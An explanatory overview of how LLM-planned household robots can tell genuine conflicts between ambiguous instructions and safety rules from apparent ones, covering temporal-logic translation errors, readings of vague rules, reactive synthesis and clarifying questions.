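# Apparent and genuine constraint conflicts in ambiguous robot instructions

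## What makes a conflict between an instruction and a safety rule real or only apparent?

Many research robots take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model receives the request, along with a description of the room and the robot's abilities, and plans the steps. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when robots should act, ask or refuse, describes a household robot whose steps are calls to skills such as find, pick, place, open, pour and use an appliance. The robot also has safety constraints, which are rules that every plan must follow whatever the person asks for. Three broad ones prohibit injuring people or animals, creating hazards such as fire or flooding, and damaging property. A rule can also be as narrow as "never put metal in the microwave".

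A request sometimes seems to conflict with a safety rule. The conflict is real if there is no acceptable way to do the task, and the robot should then say so. It may be only apparent, because the robot has misunderstood the request or has not checked its surroundings, for example by looking in a cupboard. A robot that cannot tell the difference will refuse harmless requests or carry out dangerous ones.

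### Rules that a machine can check

To check plans against a rule automatically, a designer has to write the rule in a formal language. Roboticists often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few words about time to ordinary logic. Three of them matter most for robot tasks. *Always* means that a condition holds at every moment, as in "there is always no metal in the microwave." *Eventually* means that a condition holds at at least one moment, as in "the soup is eventually hot." *Until* means that one condition holds up to the moment when another comes true, as in "the microwave stays off until its door is shut."

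The everyday words "eventually" and "until" have looser meanings than the matching operators in linear temporal logic (LTL). *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) defines "eventually" as needing only a single time-step, so a robot that heats the soup and then lets it go cold has satisfied the formula. "Until" requires the second condition to come true at some point, which people tend to miss. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate LTL formulas into English. Half of the students in one round overlooked this requirement, as did nine of the eleven in a later round.

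Mistranslating a safety rule into logic can create a conflict that the rule itself doesn't contain. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses the *until* operator to translate a rule against picking up a pie before putting fish away. Taken strictly, the formula also requires the robot to put the fish away eventually, so in a kitchen without fish, no plan for any task could satisfy it. In a longer worked example, the same team writes its "before" rules with a weaker operator that doesn't require the earlier action ever to happen.

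The request and the safety rule together form one specification that requires the soup to be hot eventually and the microwave never to contain metal. A permitted plan is one that meets both requirements using only steps the robot can perform.

### One blocked plan is not yet a conflict

When a planner proposes something forbidden, we learn only that one plan fails. Yang and colleagues built a monitor that checks the robot's actions against the rules, blocks any step that would break one, and sends the language model an explanation so that it can try again. In their longest example, the robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The model's first step, walking to the bedside table, breaks a rule about visiting the bookshelf first. Its attempt to pick up the book breaks another, because the coffee machine has to be on by then. The robot does deliver the book, but it also has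 to put the mail on the office table and visit the television and a statue before the monitor lets it stop.

In their main experiment, a planner often broke rules that did not really conflict with its tasks. The 20 simulated household tasks had up to five rules each, and the team made sure that every task could be completed within its rules. GPT-4, planning without knowledge of the rules, followed them in only 38% of runs in one set of tests and 30% in the other. With the monitor and expert-checked formulas, it completed 98% of the tasks and broke no rules. *SLoSa* (2026), a method for small planning models, uses only cases like these as training data. It includes a case only if the obvious plan reaches the goal but breaks the rule, and a planner has found another plan that reaches the goal without breaking it.

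Tasks that really were impossible got much less attention. Yang and colleagues ran only three tests in which the rules contradicted the task itself. Their system stopped without entering an unsafe state, while two planners without the monitor continued and broke the rules. However, a monitor that keeps blocking steps does not by itself prove that no permitted plan exists, since the language model may have failed to find one.

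### Four kitchens

A person says "heat the soup in the bowl". The soup is in a carton, so it has to go into a bowl first. The microwave is the only thing in the room that heats, and the rule is "no metal in the microwave". (The example adapts one from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, the paper behind KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask.)

A robot can have all the facts about a room and still not know what a person wants, solely because the instruction is ambiguous. For example, it may know that the only bowls available are a metal one and a plastic one on the counter, but not what the person means by "the bowl". If the person means the metal one, no permitted plan exists. If they mean the plastic one, or either one, the plan is easy.

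A robot can reasonably infer from the rule against microwaving metal that a person doesn't mean the metal bowl, as long as the person knows the rule and doesn't care which bowl is used. Someone who has never heard that metal and microwaves don't mix may well mean the metal one. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, has a category for choices that a safety rule can settle, such as which plate to use for buffalo wings, where any microwave-safe plate will do. About 15% of the tasks belong to this category. The robot should ask about them sparingly, although Ivanova and colleagues find a question with an obvious answer more forgivable where safety is at stake.

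*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) instead uses a pipeline that first matches each vague reference to an object in the room and only then judges safety. This keeps the safety rules from distorting the interpretation of the instruction. A possible drawback is that if the first stage selects the metal bowl, the later stages may run into a conflict that the plastic bowl would have avoided.

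Suppose instead that only the metal bowl is on the counter, the cupboards are shut, and the person adds that any bowl will do. The instruction is now clear, but whether the robot can follow it without breaking the safety rule depends on what is in the cupboards, which the robot has not checked.

Suppose the robot looks in the cupboards and finds more metal bowls but nothing else that could hold soup in a microwave. The conflict is then genuine, because no permitted plan remains, whichever bowl the person had in mind. Without the rule, the robot could pour the soup into a metal bowl and start the microwave.

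Finally, if there is no microwave, the robot cannot heat the soup even without the rule, so the instruction is infeasible.

### Facts about the kitchen and facts about the robot

A *genuine conflict* exists when no plan can do what the person meant, in the actual room, without breaking a safety constraint. In an *apparent conflict*, the task looks impossible under one reading of the instruction or one assumption about the room, but a plan within the constraints can do what the person meant in the actual room. Whether a conflict is genuine or apparent depends on what the person meant and what the room contains, regardless of how the robot interprets either.

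In an *open case*, a permitted plan exists under some of the readings and world states that the robot cannot yet rule out, but not under others. The kitchen with the shut cupboards is an open case for a robot standing at the counter. The conflict is already either genuine or apparent, depending on what is in the cupboards, and another robot that put the dishes away this morning may know which. Opening the door changes what the first robot knows but does not change the bowls. The notation of Ren and colleagues can express this difference between the facts and the robot's knowledge, because a scenario consists of an environment, an instruction and a goal, and the robot sees only part of the environment and learns about the goal only through the instruction.

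Taken literally, the definition also counts the kitchen without a microwave as a genuine conflict, because if there is no plan at all, there is no permitted plan. But no rule blocks the instruction there, and the person needs to be told "there is no microwave", not "that would be dangerous". Two further terms distinguish these cases. An *infeasible* instruction needs an object, place or skill that the robot does not have, regardless of the constraints. An *unsafe* instruction is one the robot could carry out only by breaking a constraint. Searching for a plan again without the constraints separates the two, because only an unsafe instruction will then have one.

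### A test over readings and world states

These definitions lead to a test, which is a synthesis and not a published algorithm. The test pairs each plausible reading of the request and the rule with each state the world could be in, given what the robot has seen. For each pair, it searches for a permitted plan. The conflict is genuine only if the search fails for every pair. If it fails for some pairs and succeeds for others, the case is open.

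Let R be the set of readings, W the set of world states, and P(r, w) the statement that a permitted plan exists for reading r in state w. The robot can call a conflict genuine only if P(r, w) is false for every r in R and every w in W. It does not know which pair is the true one, but if R and W contain the true reading and state, then P is false for that pair too. If P(r, w) is true for some pair, the robot cannot yet call the conflict genuine, but that pair may not be the true one.

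The test has to run over pairs because the words and the room interact. Go back to the shut cupboards, with the metal bowl on the counter and a person who has said "the bowl" and nothing more:

| | A plastic bowl is in the cupboard | The cupboard holds only metal bowls |
|---|---|---|
| "The bowl" means the one on the counter | no permitted plan | no permitted plan |
| "The bowl" means any bowl | permitted plan | no permitted plan |

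Three of the four combinations of what the person meant and what the cupboard holds make the conflict genuine, but the robot doesn't yet know which combination it faces. If it looks in the cupboard and finds only metal bowls, the conflict is genuine whatever the person meant, so it doesn't need to ask. If it asks first and the person means the bowl on the counter, the conflict is genuine whatever the cupboard holds. If the person answers "any bowl", the robot still has to check the cupboard.

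The robot does not need to list everything a cupboard might contain, which would be impossible. It can group the possible world states by whether they include a bowl that may go in the microwave, because that fact determines the result. States that differ only in the number of spoons give the same result.

Even when every pair has a permitted plan, the robot may not be ready to act, because an instruction can be ambiguous without conflicting with the rule. For example, if a ceramic bowl replaces the metal one, no reading breaks the rule, but the person may still care which bowl the soup ends up in.

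### How far-fetched may a reading be?

The test needs a plausibility cut-off for its lists of readings and possible worlds. Without one, it would almost never identify a genuine conflict, because some reading or possible world nearly always allows a plan that satisfies both the instruction and the safety rule. In the kitchen with only metal bowls, for example, the robot could count soup left on a sunny windowsill as heated, "the bowl" could mean a plastic one at the neighbours', or the inventory could be wrong. If the cut-off is too generous, conflicts remain unresolved. If it is too strict, the robot excludes the intended reading and mistakes an apparent conflict for a genuine one.

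Ivanova and colleagues limit the readings a robot must consider by using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how cooperative speakers talk. One maxim is that speakers say as much as the listener needs. A robot therefore need not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because someone who wants them unwashed has to say so. By the same reasoning, a person who meant the neighbours' bowl would have mentioned the neighbours. Ivanova and colleagues narrow the readings further by defining an instruction as ambiguous when, given the state of the environment, at least one step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. Two readings that have the same result in a given kitchen can therefore be treated as one.

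Derner's handling of AmbiK shows that this still leaves a good deal to judgement. Derner left out 55 pairs of tasks in which the choice was only between interchangeable tableware, containers or tools, reasoning that a sensible assistant would pick one and act. Answering the ambiguous versions blind, Derner chose to act on 45, ask about 9 and decline 1. Among the AmbiK tasks that stayed in, the blind answers matched the intended labels on 36 of 40 ambiguous tasks and 34 of 40 clear ones. They matched on all 150 instructions that named a missing object. One person's answers are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because deciding whether a second reading deserves attention takes more judgement than checking whether an object is on a list.

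### Which rules and which skills?

Whether a conflict is real also depends on the robot's skills and rules. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, describe a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread, where a person says "he looks tired, can you help him?" The request is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. It may be infeasible for a cleaning robot, and a massage robot may have to ask what kind of help the person wants. Likewise, adding a stove to the kitchen with only metal bowls would remove the conflict for a robot that can use a stove, but not for one that can't.

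Safety rules vary because designers increasingly let the robot's software choose or derive them on the spot. According to *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), the same tabletop instruction can carry different safety requirements in different surroundings. Its system stores constraints separately from the planner. One model selects those that apply to the task and scene, and an inspector can add new ones for situations the store does not cover. Each addition may rule out the last permitted plan for some request, so an instruction that was previously acceptable can come into genuine conflict with the rules. A constraint that the first model selects by mistake can have the same effect, but then the fault lies in the rules. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* derives concrete rules from general principles, the contents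 of the room and the robot's skills before the software receives the instruction. The person's phrasing therefore cannot affect the content of these candidate rules, although the software still has to select the relevant ones.

### What experiments call "infeasible" and "unsafe"

In experiments, researchers usually label instructions as clear, ambiguous or infeasible, and sometimes as unsafe, rather than using the terms "genuine" and "apparent". Derner uses all four labels. Park and colleagues have no unsafe class, and *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) leaves violations of safety rules out of the eight categories of its benchmark, RoboAbstention.

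Derner's label "unsafe" is close to "genuine conflict" but not equivalent. It applies when the *literal* reading of an instruction breaks a safety rule, whereas a genuine conflict depends on the intended reading. Somebody who points at a metal bowl of soup and says "put that in the microwave" has literally asked for something forbidden. If they only want hot soup, and a plastic bowl stands next to the metal one, the conflict is only apparent. The label also covers instructions from people with no authority over the robot, such as a visitor. Those count as conflicts in the sense used here only if authority is one of the rules, as in two of Derner's three settings, a production cell and a delivery robot. Derner also gives "unsafe" priority over "infeasible", so a request to microwave a metal bowl in a kitchen without a microwave would be labeled unsafe. The search with the rules removed would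 classify the same request as infeasible. The robot should refuse in either case, so only its explanation would differ.

A larger gap concerns objects that may be hidden in closed cupboards. To get definite labels, Derner tells the language model, in the household scenes used for the infeasible items, that any objects of a given kind in view are the only ones of that kind in the home. The descriptions of the production cell and the delivery robot include a sentence declaring the scene complete. These statements in effect rule out hidden objects. Yeke and colleagues instead go by what is visible, so they would label a request for a plastic bowl as having no object to refer to even if one were behind the nearest door. Both conventions give clear labels, but a robot can score well under either without working out that it should look in the cupboard.

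## How can wording make compatible instructions and rules look contradictory?

A safety rule can be as ambiguous as a request. Suppose someone clearly asks a robot to "bring the knife to the counter", but the owner of the house has also told it, "Do not carry the knife and walk near people." The owner may mean that the robot must never do either, but more likely means that it must not do both at once. The request conflicts with the rule only under the first reading.

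### The knife rule in logic

Let *c* mean that the robot is carrying the knife, *n* that it is near a person, and *k* that the knife is on the counter. LTL writes G for "always", F for "eventually", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The rule then has two translations:

- Separate bans: G ¬c ∧ G ¬n (never carry the knife, and never be near a person)
- Combined ban: G ¬(c ∧ n) (never do both at the same moment)

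The task is F(c ∧ F k), which means that the robot carries the knife at some moment and the knife is on the counter then or later. The separate bans require *c* to be false at every moment, but the task requires it to be true at some moment. Nothing the robot does can meet both requirements, so the specification is *unsatisfiable*. A program can establish this from the formulas alone, without a map of the room.

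Under the combined ban, the robot only has to keep away from people while it holds the knife. The formulas are compatible, and a permitted plan exists if there is a route to the counter that avoids people. (If people wander about, the robot may be unable to guarantee its distance, but that is a different problem from a contradiction between the formulas.)

The separate bans are stricter, so any plan that respects them also respects the combined ban. A robot that always chose the stricter reading would follow the rule the owner meant but would never bring the knife. The strict reading works better as a first check. If the robot finds a plan that satisfies the separate bans, as it would for fetching a spoon in an empty house, it can go ahead without knowing which reading the owner meant.

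### Where the extra readings come from

Even if the owner confirms the combined ban, "near" has no definite distance. A narrow kitchen may have no permitted route to the counter if "near" means within three metres, but several if it means within one. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a navigation system that turns such words into numbers. GPT-4o fills in a template with the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits, and a safety filter then overrides movements that would violate the resulting constraint. "Be extra careful near stairs" gives no numbers, so GPT-4o has to choose them.

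In simulation, the robot obeyed the two vaguest instructions, the one about stairs and "fruits can fall from the trees", in all ten runs but reached its goal in only six. In two of the failures, the system had marked too large an area as forbidden, and in the other two, the filter kept overriding the robot although a permitted path existed. The vision software caused the oversized areas, but an overly broad reading of "near" would block the robot in the same way.

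A description can also fit several objects. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) presents LIMP, which turns phrases like "the yellow cabinet above the fridge" into conditions it can test on a 3D map. It finds all the cabinets and discards those that don't fit. However, it works out "in front of" and "left of" from the origin of its map, not from where the speaker is standing. One of its instructions is to take a plush toy to a whiteboard and "watch out for the robot in front of the toy". If LIMP picked the wrong robot to avoid, and that robot stood beside the whiteboard, the delivery would seem to conflict with the warning.

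Connecting words such as "or" and "while" leave open how much of a sentence a condition covers. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." (Signal temporal logic is a relative of LTL that adds time limits and measured quantities.) This could mean that the robot must avoid A only on the way to C, or on the way to either place. If C is too far to reach in time and the only fast enough path to B runs through A, the task is possible only under the first reading.

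The word "every" causes similar trouble in instructions to a team. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a goal for "every rover" can mean that each rover must be able to secure it alone or that the rovers must secure it together. The group may easily meet a requirement that no rover could meet alone.

Speakers also leave out times and the order of tasks. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) describes a program that generates nine candidate formulas for "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube". The program asks the user whether the lamp has to come first, and a yes eliminates six. One of the remaining three still requires the lamp to be on and the cube to be in the robot's grip at the very start, which is impossible if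 the lamp is off. The program then checks the candidates against a demonstration from the user and chooses a formula that allows time for both steps. It also asks for missing details, such as a time limit or which item to pick up.

Exceptions that the speaker took for granted are harder to notice. "No metal in the microwave" sounds complete, but some microwaves come with a metal rack, and the rule's author may care only about metal inside while the microwave is running. A parent who tells the robot never to open the front door probably doesn't mean during a fire. Taken literally, both rules forbid things their authors would allow. But a robot that makes up its own exceptions could do far more harm than one that refuses, so it should generally check with the rule's author.

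### Conflicts that the translator adds

A translator can also produce a formula that nobody meant. Take the rule "do not enter the kitchen until the floor is dry", with *e* for being in the kitchen and *d* for a dry floor. The correct translation is ¬e U d, where U stands for "until". If the translator drops the "until" condition and writes G ¬e, the temporary ban becomes permanent. A request to fetch a cup from the kitchen then contradicts the rule, even though the robot could satisfy both by waiting for the floor to dry.

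*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o dropped an "until" in this way. An aerospace requirement told a navigation system to average the readings of two modules "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". In the reference translation, the averaging continues *until* one of those events occurs. GPT-4o instead made their absence a condition for starting, which lost the order of events but didn't create a permanent ban. The reference translation may itself be too strict, because its "until", like the one in the pie rule, requires one of the events to happen.

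GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 such requirements correctly, although it found 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas needed. It mostly struggled to combine them. Ma and colleagues therefore had the model break each requirement into a tree of nested conditions, then applied fixed rules to turn the tree into LTL, which raised accuracy to 88.4%.

Misplaced brackets can have the same effect as a lost "until". They caused most of the language models' mistakes in the tests reported in *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(m ∧ p) ∧ G m instead of the correct F(m ∧ p ∧ G m), where *m* means being at the monument and *p* means taking the picture. With G ("always") outside the brackets, the robot has to be at the monument from the first moment, so a robot that starts anywhere else has already failed.

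A syntax checker will not catch errors like these. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists 137 errors in failed translations, only two of them in syntax. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 18 it lacked an expected temporal operator. In 23 cases the formula was too lenient rather than too strict. It could be true even when the requirement was violated, which could hide a real conflict.

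People make these mistakes too. When Greenman and colleagues asked participants to translate English into LTL, between 28% and 47% of the answers in each round were wrong. One common error was G(Red) U (not Red), which requires a light that starts out red to stay red forever and also to stop being red. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but a light that isn't red at the start does satisfy it. If a designer made this kind of mistake in a hand-written safety rule, the robot could refuse every request, however carefully worded.

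### Keeping more than one reading

Most translators return a single formula, so the robot can't consider other readings when it checks for a conflict. Fushimi and colleagues' program instead keeps up to 40 grammatical parses of a sentence. Fixed templates then turn each parse into a formula. For instance, "avoid A" always becomes "always not in A" for some stretch of time. The program then discards malformed results, merges formulas that mean the same thing and adds up their scores.

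The merging matters because two parses can mean the same thing. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) gives "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of an ambiguous sentence that needs human supervision. The "or" can attach in two places, but the two readings are logically equivalent, because if *a* holds up to some moment and always holds from then on, it has always held. A robot would therefore waste the person's time by asking which reading they meant.

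Fushimi and colleagues tested their method on 12 sentences about reaching and avoiding places. Seven had one reading and produced one formula each. The other five had 14 readings in total, and the program found all 14. ChatGPT found 11 when asked to list the readings of the same five sentences. It missed both readings of a sentence about reaching B and then C while avoiding A. In one of its answers, the robot had to start avoiding A only once it had arrived at C, so it could drive through A on the way.

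The researchers chose the twelve sentences themselves, so the results are more a demonstration than a test of the method. The method handles only ambiguity of sentence structure. It can't yet deal properly with sentences that leave out time limits, and its templates don't cover vague words. Within those limits, it provides part of what the test for a genuine conflict needs: a list of plausible readings to check one by one.

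The scores are less useful for choosing among the readings because they come from the grammar software and measure how natural a parse looks, not what a particular speaker wants. In four of the five ambiguous sentences, the reading that applied "while avoiding A" to the smallest part of the task got the top score, and in one case it got 99% of the total. A robot that always took the top formula would often choose the least cautious reading. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing the user the path that each formula would produce, which seems much better.

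### Letting a person settle the reading

nl2spec, the tool by Cosler and colleagues, shows the user how a language model translated each part of a sentence. For the requirement that two grants "do not hold at the same time", it displays the phrase beside its small piece of formula. The user can add, edit or delete these pieces, and the model then translates the whole sentence again. The tool also queries the model several times and displays the version with the most votes, along with alternatives.

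Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate. Before any editing, nl2spec translated 44.4% correctly using Codex, a 2022 model, and 58.3% when its prompt included four examples from the same set. Cosler and colleagues counted only the expert's intended meaning as correct, even if a sentence allowed another. They also gave a weaker model, Bloom, Codex's partial translations of 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom had not. Bloom then translated four correctly, which suggests that correct partial translations help a model translate the whole sentence.

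LIMP also has the user check the translation, but doesn't require them to read logic. It lists the objects it inferred the user meant, describes the order of the task in English and accepts corrections.

Both tools rely on the user to notice mistakes, which becomes tedious if most translations are fine. ConformalNL2LTL asks the user only when it is uncertain. It builds a formula piece by piece. For each piece, it queries GPT-4o ten times and keeps the answers whose frequency meets a threshold, which conformal prediction sets using 200 solved examples. If a single answer remains, the program uses it. If several remain, it queries a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that both models gave. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If there are none, the translation stops.

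With a target of 99% correct translations, the program translated 99.24% of the instructions correctly and needed the user's help on 4%. Without the second model, it needed help on about 36.5%. Sundarsingh and colleagues also tested a version that always used GPT-4o's most frequent answer and never asked for help, which got 87.4% right. nl2spec got 73.16% right on the same instructions, but its editing features were turned off, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works with a user.

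Feng and colleagues use no such threshold and instead tell GPT-4o to ask when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another. They gave it 12 safety instructions five times each. They report that it produced correct constraints without a question in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so it never produced a wrong constraint. The result is encouraging, but 12 instructions are too few to show much about the phrasings people would use at home.

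### Does agreement prove that a conflict is real?

Even if several translations of a rule all contradict the request, the conflict may not be genuine, because the translations may share an error. Ma and colleagues report that nl2spec gave results consistent with GPT-4o's on the requirement with the lost "until", and on another where GPT-4o had dropped an "eventually". nl2spec itself works by prompting a language model, so the two methods were not independent. Repeated queries to one model are even less independent. The version of ConformalNL2LTL that always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer still got about one instruction in eight wrong.

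Adding a second model helps less on unfamiliar tasks. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their program on delivery tasks, then tested it on communication, conversation and exploration. Only 79.5% of the translations succeeded, against a target of 95%, yet the program asked the user for help on just 3.5% of the instructions. Most failures occurred because the correct answer was missing from the options of one or both models. In some of these cases, the program may have stopped because the models had no answer in common, which is at least a failure the user can see.

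The translations can also agree on a reasonable reading that the user did not intend. One instruction in the same dataset tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" an item. This could mean that the robot may deliver the item at any time, or that it must reach the street first. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge both readings but count only the first as correct, and they warn that performance may suffer if the user interprets such instructions differently from the person who supplied the examples.

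Compatible instructions and rules most clearly look contradictory when a rule leaves out an exception. If the owner never mentioned that the microwave's own rack is allowed, every faithful translation of "no metal in the microwave" into a formal constraint will ban the rack. Disagreement among translations is more informative than agreement, because one plausible translation that allows a plan leaves open whether there is a conflict. When all the translations contradict the request, the robot still needs to check the rule with someone who knows its purpose. For example, it could ask whether a ban on carrying the knife applies even in an empty house.

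## How does a formal check separate an impossible task from one that depends on the environment?

A request and a safety rule can be compatible and still leave the robot unable to complete the task. If a robot may carry a knife only while it keeps away from people, it can bring the knife to the counter in an empty kitchen, but not if someone stays at the counter all afternoon. The formulas alone don't show what that person will do, but reactive synthesis, a method for building robot controllers from formulas, can distinguish an impossible task from one that can succeed only if the environment allows it.

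### A game against the environment

A controller is a program that chooses the robot's next action, whatever its sensors report. Reactive synthesis tries to build a controller that meets a given specification by treating the problem as a game between the robot and the environment, which is everything the robot doesn't control. In each round, the environment sets the sensor values, such as whether a door is open, and the robot responds with actions. The game never ends, and the robot wins if the whole sequence of events satisfies the specification. A specification is *realizable* if the robot has a strategy that wins against every behaviour the specification allows the environment.

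The method treats doors and passers-by as if they were opponents because a strategy that works in the worst possible environment also works in an easier one.

For LTL in general, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) note in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. Roboticists therefore often restrict themselves to GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), a fragment of LTL in which every specification is an if-then statement. If the environment keeps to certain assumptions, the robot meets certain guarantees. Each side has the same parts:

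- a starting condition, such as "the door is shut at the start"
- rules for every step, such as "the robot never enters while the door is shut"
- goals that must come true again and again, such as "the robot visits the lab"

In LTL, "again and again" is written GF, or "always eventually", which means that no matter how much time has passed, the event will happen again. A program can solve GR(1) games in polynomial time, according to Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. However, the time is polynomial in the number of states of the game, and each extra yes-or-no sensor can double that number.

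The program works backwards to find out whether the environment can trap the robot. In the version that Raman and Kress-Gazit describe in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2013), it starts with the set of states in which the robot has no permitted move. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the robot into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If the set includes a possible starting state, the specification is unrealizable.

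### The lab door

Suppose a robot collects samples from a lab. It has to enter again and again, but a safety rule lets it enter only when the door is open. Let *o* mean that the door is open and *e* that the robot enters, and assume that the robot leaves by a separate exit that always works. With → for "if … then", the specification is:

- Task: GF e (the robot enters again and again)
- Rule: G(e → o) (whenever the robot enters, the door is open)

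If the door stays open, the robot can satisfy both formulas, so the specification is satisfiable. But it is unrealizable, because the door could stay shut forever. The robot would then have to break the rule or abandon the task.

Adding the assumption GF o, that the door opens again and again, makes the specification realizable. The robot waits outside and goes in when the door opens. The weaker assumption F o, that the door opens at least once, would not be enough, because the door might never open again.

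Adding the rule G ¬e, "never enter the lab", makes the specification unsatisfiable, because the task requires the robot to enter and the new rule forbids it, no matter how the door behaves. But a GR(1) formula is an if-then statement, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a door that never opened would make the whole formula true despite the contradiction. To detect the contradiction, a program has to check the robot's guarantees separately.

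An unsatisfiable result means that, under this reading of the instruction, no permitted plan exists in any state of the world. A specification that is satisfiable but unrealizable usually means that success depends on the environment. For example, if the robot needs someone else to open a door, that person may open it every hour or may have locked it permanently, and the formulas don't specify which.

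The exception is a task that requires the robot to know the future. Suppose it has to ring a bell exactly one step before the door opens. Whatever the door does, some pattern of ringing would be right, but the robot can't know in time which one. The specification is therefore unrealizable, even though a permitted course of action exists in every world state.

### Finding the requirement to blame

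The result "unrealizable" alone doesn't help a user much. In the same work, Raman and Kress-Gazit distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *deadlock*, the robot reaches a state where every move breaks a rule. In a *livelock*, it can keep moving forever but never reaches a goal.

Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, look for a minimal set of requirements that still causes the failure, so that dropping any one of them would make the failure disappear. Their program writes out the requirements for a fixed number of time steps as one Boolean formula and passes it to a standard solver, which picks out a contradictory subset. In one example, the robot starts in the kitchen, must avoid the west hall, must keep its camera on and must patrol a room that it can reach only through that hall. The subset contains the starting place, the ban on the hall and the patrol, but not the camera.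 With three or fewer time steps, the solver traces the failure to the map alone, because the robot couldn't reach the room that quickly even through the hall. Raman and Kress-Gazit generally used 15.

A minimal contradictory subset of the specification can help tell an unsafe instruction from an infeasible one. If the subset contains no safety rule, the task is impossible even without the safety rules, so the instruction is infeasible. If it does contain one, that rule may not be the only obstacle, because a specification can have several minimal contradictions. For example, the patrol room might be behind a wall as well as beyond a forbidden hall. The robot has to run the check again without the safety rules to find out.

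For unrealizable specifications, the program can extract a *counter-strategy*, a plan for the environment that defeats the robot whatever it does. Raman and Kress-Gazit turned this into a game in which the user plays the robot and the computer plays the environment. In one round, a fire-fighting robot starts on the deck of a house and has to keep visiting the porch. It may not enter the kitchen if it senses a person, or the living room if it senses fire, and a person and a fire never appear together. The computer shows a person, so the user moves to the bedroom. The computer then swaps the person for a fire, which closes the living room, and the user goes back to the deck. After a few moves, the user can see that the robot will never reach the porch.

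*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) introduced a system from the same research group that explains such failures in ordinary language. The system records how each sentence became a formula, so it can trace a problem back to the user's own words. Given "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", it can point out that the second instruction prevents the first if the person walks into the kitchen. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) reports a test of the system's language component, in which fourteen people directed a simulated robot through a building with bombs in it. The system correctly interpreted 94.1% of the 559 commands that the researchers counted. This figure doesn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone.

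### From a counter-strategy to a question

In the lab example, a person could settle the matter by saying whether the door will keep opening. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017) built a robot that works out which question to ask.

Suppose the user says "Pick up the blue cube with your right hand." The robot first *grounds* the instruction, linking its words to objects, sensors and actions and producing LTL formulas. One formula forbids picking up with the right gripper unless the robot sees a blue cube and the gripper is empty. Another sets picking up as the goal. The robot then tries to synthesize a controller. If it succeeds, it starts work. If the specification is unsatisfiable, the robot can use earlier methods to tell the user about possible causes.

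If the specification is unrealizable, the robot adds what its sensors currently show, such as a blue cube in view and an uncovered right-hand bin, and tries synthesis again. This rules out starting conditions that don't match the scene, such as a table with no cubes. If synthesis now succeeds, the robot goes ahead without asking the user. In the lab, seeing an open door would be enough only if the specification also assumed that an open door stays open, because otherwise someone could shut it after the first visit.

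If the specification is still unrealizable, the robot extracts the counter-strategy. For the blue cube, the counter-strategy might be that the cube disappears and never comes back. The robot derives an assumption that rules this out, such as that it will see a blue cube again and again. It then asks the user about the assumption, using a template filled in with the user's own name for the object: "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If the user says yes, the robot adds the assumption and attempts synthesis again, which may produce another counter-strategy and another question. The process ends when synthesis succeeds or the user has rejected every suggestion.

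The derivation of the assumption comes from Alur and colleagues. Their program treats the counter-strategy as a small diagram of states and looks for statements that are true on every path through it. The opposite of any such statement is an assumption that the counter-strategy breaks. In the lab, the counter-strategy is simply to keep the door shut, and it yields several candidates:

| True of the counter-strategy | Derived assumption |
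|---|---|
| The door is shut at some point. | The door is always open. |
| The door is shut twice in a row at some point. | Whenever the door is shut, it is open at the next step. |
| From some point on, the door is always shut. | The door opens again and again. |

All of these make the task realizable, but the last requires the least of the environment. A user who doesn't expect the door to always be open might well expect someone to keep opening it. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes finding the least restrictive assumption as a usual additional goal of such methods. Alur and colleagues construct the weakest assumptions of each form, but their search stops at a depth the user sets, so it can miss an assumption that would have worked.

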